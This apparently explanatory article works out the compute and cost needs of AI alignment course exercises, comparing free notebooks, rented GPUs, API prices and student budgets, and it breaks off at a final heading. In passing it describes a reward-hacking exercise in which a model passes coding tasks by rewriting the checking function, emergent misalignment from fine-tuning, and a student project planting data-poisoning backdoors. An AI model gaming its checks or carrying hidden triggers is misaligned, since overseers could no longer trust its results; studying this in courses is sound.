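# Computing Resources for University Courses in AI Alignment

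## What an alignment exercise needs to run

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. University courses in the subject often have students test a language model, examine its internal workings or retrain it. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. A 7B model has seven billion parameters.

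Models of that size usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. A GPU's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. Most student laptops can run only a small model, so a course has to find hardware or get access to someone else's. There are five common ways to do that: free online notebooks, which come with a modest GPU; money for each student to spend; credits, which are a prepaid balance on one provider's service, often donated and often with an end date; an allocation, which is a grant of time on a university or national computer; and shared remote services such as the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs large models for many researchers at once. Which of these is sufficient depends mostly on the exercise.

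### Four kinds of exercise

The simplest exercise is to question a model and score its answers. Students might write 500 questions that invite a model to flatter the user, collect the replies, and have a second model grade each one. This takes only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Students usually get this access through an API, an interface that lets a program send requests to a model on someone else's computers, at a price per million tokens. They need no GPU, and the method works on the strongest commercial models, whose developers keep the parameters secret.

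Finding out why a model answers as it does requires white-box access, the ability to read and change what happens inside the model as it runs. A model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between input and output. Students can record these and look for patterns, or they can make an intervention, which means changing the activations during a run to see how the output changes. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that takes three lines of code. It sets three neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 while the model processes the words "The truth is the". The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth".

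Commercial APIs don't work for this exercise because they don't expose activations, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out. The exercise needs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and change. Most open-weight models belong to a model family, a set of models in several sizes that one developer has trained in a similar way. Well-known examples are Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

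Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A class might fine-tune a model on a few hundred pieces of bad medical advice and then check whether it also misbehaves on questions unrelated to medicine. For each example, the software runs the model, compares its predictions with the example's text, and computes gradients, which show how to adjust each trainable parameter to reduce the error.

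Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on scores instead of examples to copy. The model generates several answers to a prompt, a program or another model gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. RL suits alignment teaching because students can watch reward hacking, in which a model learns to get the reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Aria Wong built one such exercise from programming problems, which the model can pass by writing its own version of the function that checks its code.

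### Working out the memory

Software usually stores each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes, so a 7B model needs 14 GB of memory for its parameters. Quantization means storing the parameters with fewer bits. At 4 bits (half a byte), the same model needs 3.5 GB. The rounding usually lowers quality a little. In a white-box exercise, it also changes the activations that students are studying, which is a reason to avoid quantization there if memory allows.

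Running the model takes somewhat more memory than this. A rule of thumb in the University of Virginia's *Calculating GPU Memory Requirements* adds a fifth for activations, which makes 16.8 GB. The model also needs a cache while it generates text, to store some intermediate results for every earlier token instead of computing them again. The University of Virginia gives the cache's size as context length (the number of tokens in play) × 2 × the number of layers × the width of the model × bytes per number. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so each token takes about half a megabyte, and a context of 4,096 tokens takes 2.1 GB.

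That sounds harmless until a class runs many prompts at once. The cache grows in proportion to both the context length and the batch size, the number of texts that the GPU processes together, as the cloud company CoreWeave explains in its documentation. Eight conversations of 4,096 tokens need 17 GB of cache, more than the parameters themselves. (Many newer models share cache entries between parts of a layer and get by with a fraction of this.)

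Requirements become large when an exercise involves training. Full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, normally uses the Adam optimizer. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and uses them to decide how far to change the parameter. Most training also uses mixed precision, which does the heavy computation in 16-bit numbers and keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameters to record updates too small for 16 bits. The breakdown below follows *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026), and *SlideDP* (2026) gives the same figures.

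| What the GPU must hold | Bytes per parameter | For a 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Master copy of the parameters, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 56 GB |
| Total, before activations | 16 | 112 GB |

*ChunkFT* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) counts 18 bytes instead, because it assumes 32-bit gradients. The difference hardly matters to a course. The large GPUs in most universities have 80 GB, and in the paper's tests, ordinary full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B ran out of memory on one of these GPUs even with a single example at a time.

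LoRA avoids most of this memory use by leaving the original parameters fixed and training small added matrices beside them. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million parameters, so full fine-tuning at 16 bytes each needs 268 MB. LoRA adds two matrices, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, whose product has the same shape as the original. Together they hold 131,072 parameters, less than 1 percent as many. Only these need gradients, a master copy and running averages, so they take about 2 MB. The frozen matrix still takes 2 bytes per parameter, or 34 MB, which brings the total to 36 MB instead of 268 MB. The saving is similar for whole models. *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts full fine-tuning of a 70B model at 1,120 GB and LoRA at 142 GB.

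LoRA does little to reduce the memory needed for activations. Software computes gradients by working backward through the layers, so it has to store the activations from the forward run. Memory use therefore rises with batch size. Liu and colleagues measured LoRA on Llama 2 7B with texts of up to 1,024 tokens and found that it took 14.2 GB with one example at a time, 20.2 GB with eight, 26.2 GB with sixteen and 64.9 GB with sixty-four. A 24 GB card has enough memory for eight examples but not for sixteen.

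Those figures already include gradient checkpointing, which discards most activations and recomputes them when needed. This adds about 30 percent more computation and saves over 80 percent of the activation memory, according to *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*. Students who are still short of memory can use QLoRA, which combines LoRA with quantization. It stores each frozen parameter in 4 bits and each added one in 16, according to *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025), so the frozen part of a 7B model takes 3.5 GB. Full fine-tuning can also be feasible on small GPUs. The method in *ChunkFT* keeps the optimizer's data on the GPU for only one slice of the model at a time and stores the rest in the computer's ordinary memory. It fits a 7B model into 13.7 GB, though it took about a quarter longer than LoRA in the paper's test.

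None of this makes the very large models practical for coursework. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB for its parameters alone at 2 bytes each, and a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB. Full fine-tuning needs at least about 6.5 TB. Engineers at the data company Snowflake fine-tuned the model on one eight-GPU machine using LoRA, 8-bit parameters and extensive custom engineering, but reproducing that is too much work for a problem set. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the practical limit for a lab with high-end GPUs at about 70B parameters. Above that size, a researcher typically has to split the model across several machines and make the experiment's code work with the split.

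Many academics don't have high-end GPUs. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers in April 2024 and found that the most common models were the RTX 3090 (24 GB), the A6000 (48 GB) and the A100 (80 GB).

### Why reinforcement learning costs more

In supervised fine-tuning the text already exists, so the GPU can process all its tokens in one parallel pass. In RL the model has to generate the text first, one token at a time, and the GPU must read the parameters from memory again for each token. *SortedRL* (2026) divides a round of RL into three stages: generating answers, scoring them, and updating the parameters. The update resembles a step of supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't require the other two stages.

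How much extra time generation takes depends on how long the answers are. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports that generation took at least half of the training time for a 1.5B model on four 48 GB GPUs. *SortedRL* reports that it took 70 percent of the computing resources with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements from 70 to over 90 percent. These papers propose or review ways to speed up generation, so they may emphasize how slow it is, but all of them put its share at half or more. A class exercise with short answers should be near the lower end of this range.

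Two other things increase the GPU time RL needs. Standard RL training waits for the whole batch of answers before updating the model, so one long answer delays the update. A reward is also a single number for an entire answer, whereas a worked example shows the right token at every position, so RL learns less from each answer and usually needs many more of them to make progress. RL can also need more memory, since the GPU may have to hold a generation cache, and sometimes a second model to score answers, in addition to everything fine-tuning requires.

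### What it costs to rent

Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* and Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* list hourly rates. The third column of the table shows what each card can run, using the Virginia rule of thumb of 2 bytes per parameter plus 20%.

| GPU | Memory | Largest model at 16 bits | Runpod, 2 December 2026 | Lambda, 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 10B | $0.89 | not listed |
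| A100 | 80 GB | 33B | $2.09–2.19 | $2.79 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 33B | $2.89–4.39 | $3.29–4.29 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 58B | $5.29 | not listed |

Prices can change fast enough to disrupt a budget. Runpod charged $7.99 an hour for a B200, a newer 180 GB card, on 21 November and $8.99 on 2 December. In November it also advertised a cheaper tier, Community Cloud, with A100s from $1.19 an hour.

API prices vary far more between models than between companies. Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of 13 November 2026, lists the cheapest of the newest Claude models, Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. The most expensive of them, Claude Fable 5.2, costs eighty times as much, at $8 and $40. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10. Some older Claude models cost more, up to $15 and $75 for Claude Opus 4.1. On 27 September 2026, OpenAI charged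 the same as Haiku 5.5 for GPT-6 Luna, the same as Sonnet 5.5 for GPT-6 Sol, and $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also halves the price for requests that can wait, as most homework can.

A course can also pay a company to do the training, though there are fewer options than before. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, still offers LoRA training on open-weight models with 4 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, as of 13 November 2026, lists Qwen3-8B at $0.195 per million tokens for reading prompts, $0.60 for generating text and $0.44 for training. The same page shows that Tinker dropped all its Llama models in June 2026, so anyone who had written an assignment around one had to rewrite it.

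### One small exercise of each kind

Putting 500 questions to Claude Haiku 5.5 costs 9 cents if each question and each reply is 300 tokens long. Having Sonnet 5.5 grade the replies adds $1.25, more than the replies themselves cost, if it reads 1,000 tokens of instructions and text and writes 50 tokens for each one. If the student tests Fable 5.2 instead, the replies cost $7.20 and the whole exercise costs $8.45. Reasoning is billed as output, so if the model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, the Fable version costs another $60.

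The three-neuron intervention needs about 19 GB of GPU memory for an 8B model, so it fits on an RTX 4090. A three-hour session at Runpod's rate costs $2.67. The intervention runs in seconds, so nearly all of that money pays for time when the GPU is idle while the student debugs.

LoRA fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples took Liu and colleagues about an hour (3,653 seconds) on an H800, a GPU closely related to the H100. That would cost $3 to $4.50 at H100 prices. On Tinker, one pass over 1,000 examples of 700 tokens each would cost 31 cents with Qwen3-8B.

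A modest RL exercise on the same service might run for 100 rounds, with eight prompts per round and eight answers per prompt, for a total of 6,400 answers. With 200 tokens per prompt and 500 per answer, the student pays about $0.25 for reading the prompts, $1.92 for generating the answers and $1.97 for training. The total of $4.14 is about thirteen times the cost of the fine-tuning job. That is still inexpensive, but 100 short rounds may not produce a result worth examining.

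Wong's reward-hacking exercise gives a better idea of what an interesting result takes. It trains a 4B Qwen model with LoRA for 200 rounds, and the model finds the loophole after 80 to 100 rounds. One run takes about three hours on four H200s and costs $63 at Runpod's December rate, but a study needs more than one run. Wong's request on Manifund, a site where researchers seek funding, puts the whole study's cost at $7,909, of which $7,025 went on GPUs and the rest on API calls to a judge model.

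A class can shorten the exercise. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* cut a run from more than 40 hours to 5 on a single RTX 6000 by using smaller batches and feeding in ready-made examples of the hack. Renting the card for the shorter run would cost between $5 and $14, depending on which version of the RTX 6000 is used. The drawback is that students no longer see the model discover the hack unaided.

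### What each way of supplying compute allows

Most of the table below follows from the arithmetic, but two entries need explanation. Credits for GPU rental work like money, while API credits buy black-box access and perhaps a training service. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that the software behind NDIF, a shared remote service, can express training loops and weight updates as well as interventions. But many users share each loaded model, so the service is poorly suited to an RL run that needs several GPUs to itself for hours.

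| Way of supplying compute | Questioning a model | Reading and changing activations | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free notebooks with small models | Yes, small open-weight models | Yes, small models | LoRA on small models | Toy runs only |
| Money for each student | Yes, any model with a public API | Yes, on a rented GPU | Yes, a few dollars per LoRA run | Yes, from a few dollars to about $60 per run |
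| Company credits | Yes, the models on that company's service | Not through a commercial API; yes with GPU credits | Only with GPU credits or a training service | Only with GPU credits or a training service |
| University and national computers | Yes, open-weight models | Yes, up to about 70B without great effort | Yes, with LoRA for all but small models | Yes, if the allocation covers several GPUs for hours |
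| Shared remote services such as NDIF | Yes, the models it hosts | Yes, including models too large for one machine | Small experiments at most | Impractical |

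## The case for free notebooks and small models

A student needs a browser and an account to join a course built on free notebooks. A notebook is a document that mixes text with blocks of code, which the reader can run and change. Services such as Google Colab run that code on their own computers, sometimes with a GPU. Nobody has to apply for an allocation, enter a card number or install anything, and computing for 2,000 students costs the university no more than computing for 20.

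People who favor this arrangement also think small models are good enough to teach the methods. Recording activations, changing them and fine-tuning with LoRA take the same steps on a 1B model as on a 70B one, and on the small model a student can repeat an experiment ten times in an afternoon. Whether the results also hold for larger models is a harder question. Universities already teach machine learning this way. The notebooks MIT OpenCourseWare lists for a spring 2024 graduate course all use Colab and range from predicting heart disease to fine-tuning with LoRA. That wasn't an alignment course, but an instructor could turn the LoRA notebook into an alignment exercise mostly by changing the dataset.

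### A curriculum with no GPU

*Building Machine Learning Systems from First Principles* (Vijay Janapa Reddi, 2026) describes TinyTorch, a 20-module curriculum that needs no GPU and runs on a computer with 4 GB of RAM. Students write their own version of PyTorch, the library most AI researchers use to build and train models. They start with arrays of numbers, add code that computes gradients, and then write an optimizer. By module 13 they have a working transformer, the design behind today's language models.

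TinyTorch comes with about 1,000 images of handwritten digits and about 350 short question-and-answer conversations. Together they take up less than 50 MB, and models train on them in minutes without an internet connection. Reddi chose them for students in regions with poor internet access, in computer labs with restricted networks, and in developing countries where cloud datasets are hard to use.

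Reddi's case for building small systems draws on older computer science courses. In 1987 Andrew Tanenbaum wrote MINIX, a small operating system for teaching, because real ones were too complicated for a student to understand as a whole. Reddi thinks PyTorch is now too complicated in the same way. The argument also applies well to white-box exercises, because a student who has written every layer of a transformer can record an activation by adding a line of code, and knows exactly which calculation produced it.

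TinyTorch's approach works poorly for exercises about model behavior. The paper's example transformer has two layers, a width of 64 and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 200,000 parameters. A model that small can't flatter a user or refuse a harmful request in any interesting way. TinyTorch is meant to teach the engineering of machine learning systems, and Reddi sends students who need GPU skills right away to PyTorch tutorials. Reddi leaves it to future work to test whether students learn more with TinyTorch.

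TinyTorch is also 100 to 10,000 times slower than PyTorch. One image-processing step that takes PyTorch 10 milliseconds takes a student's version 97 seconds. Reddi counts this as a benefit because students experience the slowness before they learn how to fix it. That makes sense in a course about making software fast, but students in an alignment course would mostly be waiting, so alignment courses usually run a ready-made model of 1B parameters or more on a free GPU.

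### How Colab's free tier works

When a student runs a notebook, Colab starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer that only that student's account can use. Colab deletes the machine and any files on it after it has been idle for a while, but the notebook itself stays saved in Google Drive.

Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Colab, as of September 2026, says that free notebooks can run for at most 12 hours, and for less if demand is high or the student has already used a lot. Google "heavily" restricts free access to GPUs and doesn't guarantee one. The types of GPU on offer, the idle timeout and the overall usage limits change over time, and Google doesn't publish them, so an instructor can't look up how many GPU hours a class will get.

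Google gives priority to people who are actively programming in a notebook. This suits a student who runs a cell, looks at the result and edits the code, but it's bad for one who leaves a three-hour training run unattended.

Some kinds of use can end a free session without warning. The April 2024 version of Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists remote control through SSH (a way to operate another computer from a terminal) or a remote desktop, working mainly through a web interface instead of the notebook, training chess programs, and running workers for distributed computing. An alignment student could easily break the rule about web interfaces, because an obvious way to test a model is to build a chat window for it. Students can avoid this by sending their prompts from notebook cells.

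Google also bans some activities on every tier, including using several accounts to get around the limits. A student who runs out of GPU time the night before a deadline will probably think of opening a second account, so instructors should warn students against it.

### From free research tool to paid service

Google released an early version of Colab in 2014 with the team behind Jupyter, the open-source notebook software it is based on. Paid plans came in February 2020. Li reported in *Google introduces Colab Pro w/ faster GPUs, more memory, and longer runtimes* that Colab Pro cost $9.99 a month and was available only in the US. Subscribers got T4 and P100 GPUs, while free users had the older K80. Free users now get the T4, which only subscribers got in 2020, though they aren't always given a GPU.

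Google later began selling compute units, which users can spend on GPU time with or without a subscription. They started at $9.99 for 100, according to TRPlane, and the free tier stayed as it was. When Chris McCormick checked the rates in March 2026 for *Colab GPUs Features & Pricing*, a T4 cost 12 cents an hour, an L4 17 cents, and an 80 GB A100 75 cents. McCormick remembers Colab as an "insane, completely free service" with high-end GPUs, and suspects that image generators ended that by attracting many more users. McCormick thinks Google now charges about the market rate, though 75 cents is little more than a third of what Runpod charged for an A100 in December.

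In 2025, Google offered a limited number of free one-year Colab Pro subscriptions to students and faculty at US institutions. This would have solved many of the problems above for those who qualified, but Google has closed the offer to new sign-ups. People who already have a free subscription keep it only until their year ends, and they lose it permanently if they buy a personal subscription before then.

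A newer offer from Google probably isn't a replacement. Google's *Start the semester with one year of Gemini, on us* offers US college students a free year of Google AI Pro and students elsewhere the smaller AI Plus plan. According to MacRumors' *College Students Can Get a Free Year of Google AI Pro* (2026), sign-ups close on 31 December 2026, and AI Pro renews after the free year at $19.99 a month unless the student cancels. Paid Google AI plans include Colab compute units, but Google excludes free trials from that benefit, including promotional and extended ones, so an instructor shouldn't count on the free year for GPU time.

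### Kaggle's weekly allowance

Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns, also has free notebooks, with a weekly GPU allowance that users can plan around. *6 Free Cloud GPUs* (Sarı, updated November 2026) puts the allowance at typically 30 hours, with sessions of up to 12 hours and 20 GB of saved files. Each session can have two T4 GPUs. Students have to verify a phone number before they can use the GPUs, and they may have to queue at busy times.

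The 30-hour GPU quota can vary from week to week, as Packt's *Getting the most out of Notebooks* warns, although GMI Cloud's *Best Free GPU Cloud Options for AI Startups and Researchers* calls it guaranteed. Students can see their own quota in their accounts. An allowance that usually stays near 30 hours is still much easier to build a course on than one that Google doesn't disclose.

Kaggle users can also edit and test code without a GPU, then turn one on only to run the finished notebook from top to bottom, according to an older Kaggle post on NVIDIA's developer site. Students spend most of their homework time debugging, so this can save most of their GPU quota.

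Kaggle's allowance resets on Friday evening, according to the University of Notre Dame's *CSE 40657/60657*, a language processing course that sent students there in 2023. If that is still right, a Sunday deadline is better for students than a Friday afternoon one, because those who have used up their hours get a new allowance just before the work is due.

### What fits on a T4

A T4 nominally has 16 GB of memory, but McCormick notes that 1 GB goes to error correction. The table compares the memory that several exercises need with the remaining 15 GB. The figures for reading activations come from the Virginia rule of thumb, and the 16-bit LoRA figure is Liu and colleagues' measurement. The 4-bit figures are estimates made by subtracting the 10.5 GB that quantization saves, and real use will be somewhat higher.

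| Exercise | Memory | Fits on one T4? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations, 1B model | 2.4 GB | Yes |
| Reading activations, 3B model | 7.2 GB | Yes |
| Reading activations, 7B model | 16.8 GB | No |
| LoRA on a 7B model at 16 bits, one example at a time | 14.2 GB | Barely |
| LoRA on a 7B model at 4 bits, one example at a time | about 4 GB | Yes |
| LoRA on a 7B model at 4 bits, eight at a time | about 10 GB | Yes |
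| LoRA on a 7B model at 4 bits, sixteen at a time | about 16 GB | No |
| Full fine-tuning, 1B model | 16 GB before activations | No |

Models of 1B to 3B parameters leave plenty of memory for white-box work. The 3B model in the table could run in its original 16-bit form, with about half the card's memory free for long prompts and recorded activations.

For fine-tuning, time is a bigger problem than memory. McCormick lists the H100 at about 15 times the T4's peak speed, so the 7B LoRA job that took Liu and colleagues an hour on a GPU similar to the H100 would take around 15 hours on a T4. Colab would end the session before the job finished. A 1B model needs about a seventh of the computation, so the same job would take a little over two hours. GMI Cloud names 7B as the largest model for LoRA on free Colab, which is right as far as memory goes, but a class that wants results the same evening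 would need a smaller model or far fewer examples.

In McCormick's tests, a fine-tuning run with texts of 1,024 tokens took about 2 hours 10 minutes on a T4, 47 minutes on an L4 and 10 minutes on an A100. The T4 was so slow partly because its small memory made gradient checkpointing necessary. At the March rates, the run would cost about 26 cents on a T4 and 9 cents on a 40 GB A100.

The T4 also can't compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that most newer models use. The older float16 format can't hold numbers above about 65,000, so training can become unstable when values go out of range. McCormick doesn't know how often this matters in practice, but finds it a nuisance to change the format in several places whenever the GPU changes. An instructor who writes a notebook on an A100 should run it on a T4 before giving it to students.

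Google's June 2026 announcement of a command-line tool for Colab includes an example of a realistic exercise. The example uses QLoRA on a T4 to fine-tune Gemma 3 1B to write better database queries, then downloads the small trained matrices and shuts down the machine. A class could use the same code to train the model on bad medical advice instead.

Other exercises don't work on free notebooks. Wong's reward-hacking run used four H200s, far more than any free notebook offers. Kaggle's second T4 helps less than it seems to, because the two 16 GB cards don't act as a single 32 GB card. Sarı points out that software has to split a model between the cards if it needs more than 16 GB. That is feasible for reading activations in a 7B model, but it adds a complication unrelated to alignment.

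Google Cloud will shut down its T4s on 1 August 2027, including those in Colab Enterprise, the version for businesses. The notice doesn't mention free Colab or Kaggle. But Kaggle retired its P100s on the same day as Google Cloud, 15 September 2026, so it may well retire its T4s in August 2027 too. Google Cloud recommends the L4 as one replacement. The L4 has 24 GB of memory and supports bfloat16, so free users would benefit if they got it, but a course for fall 2027 shouldn't depend on either card.

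### When there is no GPU before the deadline

The main objection to free notebooks is that the GPU may be unavailable when students need it. This happened to a group at the University of Padua in June 2026. In *T4 GPU not always available on Colab*, Pontello told the course forum that free Colab sometimes gave the group only a CPU, on which its models couldn't run. Someone replied that students could select the T4 from a menu, but Pontello had already tried that and got a message that no T4 was available.

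One forum thread can't show how common this is, but the problem follows from Google's rules. Free users get what is left over, and those who have used a lot recently get less. A class working toward the same deadline has many heavy users at once. I think this objection is decisive against any assignment that needs a free GPU for hours on a particular night, but much weaker against assignments that instructors design to tolerate interruptions.

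The simplest protection is to keep the part that needs a GPU short. Calvin University aims for notebooks that demonstrate one concept, take less than 15 minutes to complete and run in less than 5. Fine-tuning can come close to this target. In McCormick's test with shorter texts of 512 tokens, 500 training steps took about 12 minutes on a T4. Students can retry a 12-minute job later the same morning, which they can't do with an eight-hour job.

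Longer runs need checkpoints, which are saved copies of the training state. LoRA keeps these small. In the earlier example, it added 131,072 parameters for one weight matrix. Doing the same for four weight matrices in each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers gives 16.8 million trained parameters, which take up 34 MB at 16 bits each. Saving the optimizer's data, so that training can resume where it stopped, takes about another 200 MB. If the notebook saves a checkpoint to Google Drive every ten minutes, a student who is disconnected loses at most ten minutes of work, plus the time spent waiting for another GPU.

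For white-box exercises, students can save a model's activations and analyze them without a GPU. In a 3B model with 28 layers and a width of 3,072, the activations at the end of every layer take up 172 KB per token at 16 bits. Saving them for only the last token of each of 500 prompts takes 86 MB, which a laptop can handle easily. Saving them for every token takes 8.6 GB if each prompt is 100 tokens long, so it helps to decide in advance which activations the exercise needs.

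The instructor can even record the activations once and give everyone the file. Students can then use any computer to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something about the text from the activations. They can't intervene on the model with the file alone, because seeing the effect of a changed activation requires running the rest of the model again.

Students may get errors if a course shares that file through Google Drive, because Google limits how often people can read a file and lists popular shared files as a typical cause. Thousands of small files can also make Drive time out. A single file on a university web server avoids both problems.

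The last fallback is a version of the assignment that runs on ordinary processors. GPT-2's smallest version has 124 million parameters, takes up half a gigabyte at 32 bits and runs on almost any laptop. Students can record and change its activations with the same code they would use on a larger model. It wasn't trained to follow instructions, though, so it's little use for studying flattery or refusals. An instructor could let students develop everything on GPT-2 and use the T4 only for a final run on a 3B model. Students who can't get a GPU could still earn full marks for their GPT-2 results.

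When students on a group project edit the same Colab notebook together, one person's version can overwrite another's. Neuromatch, which teaches online courses through Colab, tells its students not to edit notebooks this way for that reason.

A student who is still stuck can pay for compute time. At McCormick's March rates, $10 buys 84 hours on a T4. A positive balance also lifts the restrictions on how free users can work, though Google still doesn't guarantee a GPU. The university may not be able to pay on the student's behalf. The University of Dayton, for example, limits university accounts to the free version, and its support team can't provide paid additions (*Google Colaboratory (Colab)*, 2025). A student there would need a personal account and a way to pay online.

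## The case for giving each student money to spend

Giving students money lets them choose computing resources that suit their projects, whereas a free notebook gives everyone the same small GPU. One group can spend $50 on API calls to compare commercial models while another rents a 24 GB GPU to study the internals of an 8B model, and the instructor doesn't have to know in advance what either will need.

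The sums are modest because most of the small exercises priced earlier cost under $10. Supporters also expect most students to stay well below their limit, so a generous limit needn't lead to a large bill. Courses at Harvard and Bowie State University provide some evidence for this.

### Harvard's AI safety course

In fall 2025 Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works part-time at OpenAI, taught the university's first AI safety course, CS 2881. It had about 70 students, roughly half experienced undergraduates and the rest graduate students. They did research projects instead of weekly problem sets, and the course reimbursed their computing costs up to a limit for each assignment.

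*AI Safety Course Intro Blog* describes a "homework zero", due on 4 August before the course began, for which Barak offered to reimburse applicants up to $40 in computing costs. Applicants had to replicate a version of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also misbehaves on unrelated questions. Barak capped enrollment partly because compute was limited, and used the homework to help select students.

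Forty dollars was plenty for this task. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, three students who wrote up the first week of the course, say the homework followed work by Turner and colleagues, who produced the effect in a 0.5B model with LoRA. Even at the $3 to $4.50 calculated earlier for a LoRA run on a 7B model, $40 covers roughly nine to thirteen attempts.

Another student, Valerio Pepe, reversed the homework by testing whether good behavior also spreads. Pepe expanded 50 questions about bioethics into 6,000 and instructed Llama 3.2 1B to answer them using four principles of bioethics. Pepe then fine-tuned the same model on its answers, with the instructions removed. On questions about environmental policy, its alignment score rose from 77.6 to 82.4. The scores are hard to trust because the judge was another copy of the same 1B model. A better judge is affordable, though, and Pepe used GPT-4o in a follow-up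 experiment. The training would take under an hour on an H100 and cost $2.50 to $4, based on scaling down from the 7B run.

Pepe's work was one of the short experiments that student groups presented in class most weeks. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), Barak wrote that he was pleasantly surprised by how well these went and thought it useful for students to present approaches that had failed. Failed approaches cost money too, so a spending limit should be well above the price of one successful run.

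For the midterm, groups replicated one of five suggested papers and added a small twist, such as testing the result on a different model or dataset. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, writes in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* that each group had a budget of about $50 for this. The limit for each final project was about $500. Most students worked in groups of two to four, and they either extended a replication or did open-ended research, then wrote a 5-to-10-page paper and presented a poster. With about 23 final projects, Harvard could have paid around $11,500 for them, but it probably paid far less, since Rinberg reports that most students used "much less" than the limits.

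Low spending doesn't prove that students had all the compute they could use. They had only about a month for the final project, and several asked for more time in Harvard's 2025 course evaluation. Longer projects would probably have cost more. One student thanked Barak for OpenAI credits, which may have paid for work that students would otherwise have submitted claims for. Still, the recurring complaints in Rinberg's summary of student feedback were about organization, time and technical depth, not money for computing. Some students wanted more projects, and another replication like the midterm would cost at most $1,000 in compute for 20 groups.

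### What the students built

The final projects in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) needed very different kinds of access. One group collected answers from seven major language models to 4,410 prompts and trained a classifier that identified which model had written a text with 89 percent accuracy. If every model answered every prompt, using 300 input and 300 output tokens each time, the 30,870 replies would cost about $6 at the current price of Claude Haiku 5.5 and $111 at the current price of Sonnet 5.5. Another group had five models draft civil complaints for people without lawyers and found invented case law in 5 to over 30 percent of the citations or drafts it checked, depending on the model.

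Other projects needed white-box access. One group used Llama 3.1 8B, which at 16-bit precision is too large for a free T4 GPU. The students added activations that represent a concept and then asked the model about them. It identified the concept only 20 percent of the time, but classified how strongly they had added it with up to 70 percent accuracy. Another group studied attacks on the Gemma 3 family and found that the 1B to 4B models were vulnerable, while those of 12B and above resisted. A class limited to free notebooks might have seen only the smaller, vulnerable models.

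The project with the most training runs fine-tuned 175 copies of Llama 3.1 8B to measure how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off. The backdoor activated half the time when poisoned examples made up 3.6 percent of the training data. If each run took as long as the 7B run priced above, all 175 would cost $525 to $790 on a rented H100, which is over the limit. At 31 cents each, the price of a short Qwen3-8B run on Tinker, they would cost $54. A group with a fixed budget has good reason to compare these prices before it starts.

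### What students spent at Bowie State

*GPU Programming for AI Workflow Development on AWS SageMaker* (Srinivasan, Alabsi and colleagues, 2025) gives more exact spending figures for a course at Bowie State University in Maryland. About 39 students took the course in fall 2024 and spring 2025 to learn GPU programming and use it to build AI systems. The costs are relevant even though it isn't an alignment course, because students in both subjects rent a GPU, write code on it and spend much of their time fixing errors.

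Bowie State gave each student access to Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing service, and paid with credits bought through a National Science Foundation grant. A machine with one GPU cost $1.262 an hour on average, and one with up to three GPUs cost $2.314. Students typically used 40 to 45 hours over the semester, at an average cost of $50 to $60 each. They could ask for more, up to $100, but nobody did.

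Students used most of those hours for labs and assignments, and group projects took less than two GPU hours on average. These hours exclude AWS Educate, a free Amazon service that the course used for some assessments, so students' total use was somewhat higher.

At Runpod's December rates, 45 hours would cost $40 on an RTX 4090 and $94 to $99 on an A100. An alignment course with the same lab time could therefore do white-box work on models of up to about 10 billion parameters for less than Bowie State paid.

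Students had to learn how to rent the machines, which a free notebook doesn't require. Midway through fall 2024, they had little confidence in setting up cloud GPUs. Srinivasan and colleagues think this was because students had trouble configuring the GPUs and connecting machines to the same network. Scripts that automated the setup seem to have helped, though some students still struggled to run them.

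The course also offered extra credit to students who designed their own lab. Nobody tried in fall 2024. Three students did in spring 2025, but none of their labs fully met the course's goals, perhaps because they were working during finals week. For similar reasons, Rinberg thinks Harvard's loosely structured course would have gone less well with only undergraduates. The freedom to choose a model and a method probably helps students with some research experience most, while beginners may learn as much from fixed labs and $50 of GPU time.

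### BlueDot's rapid grants

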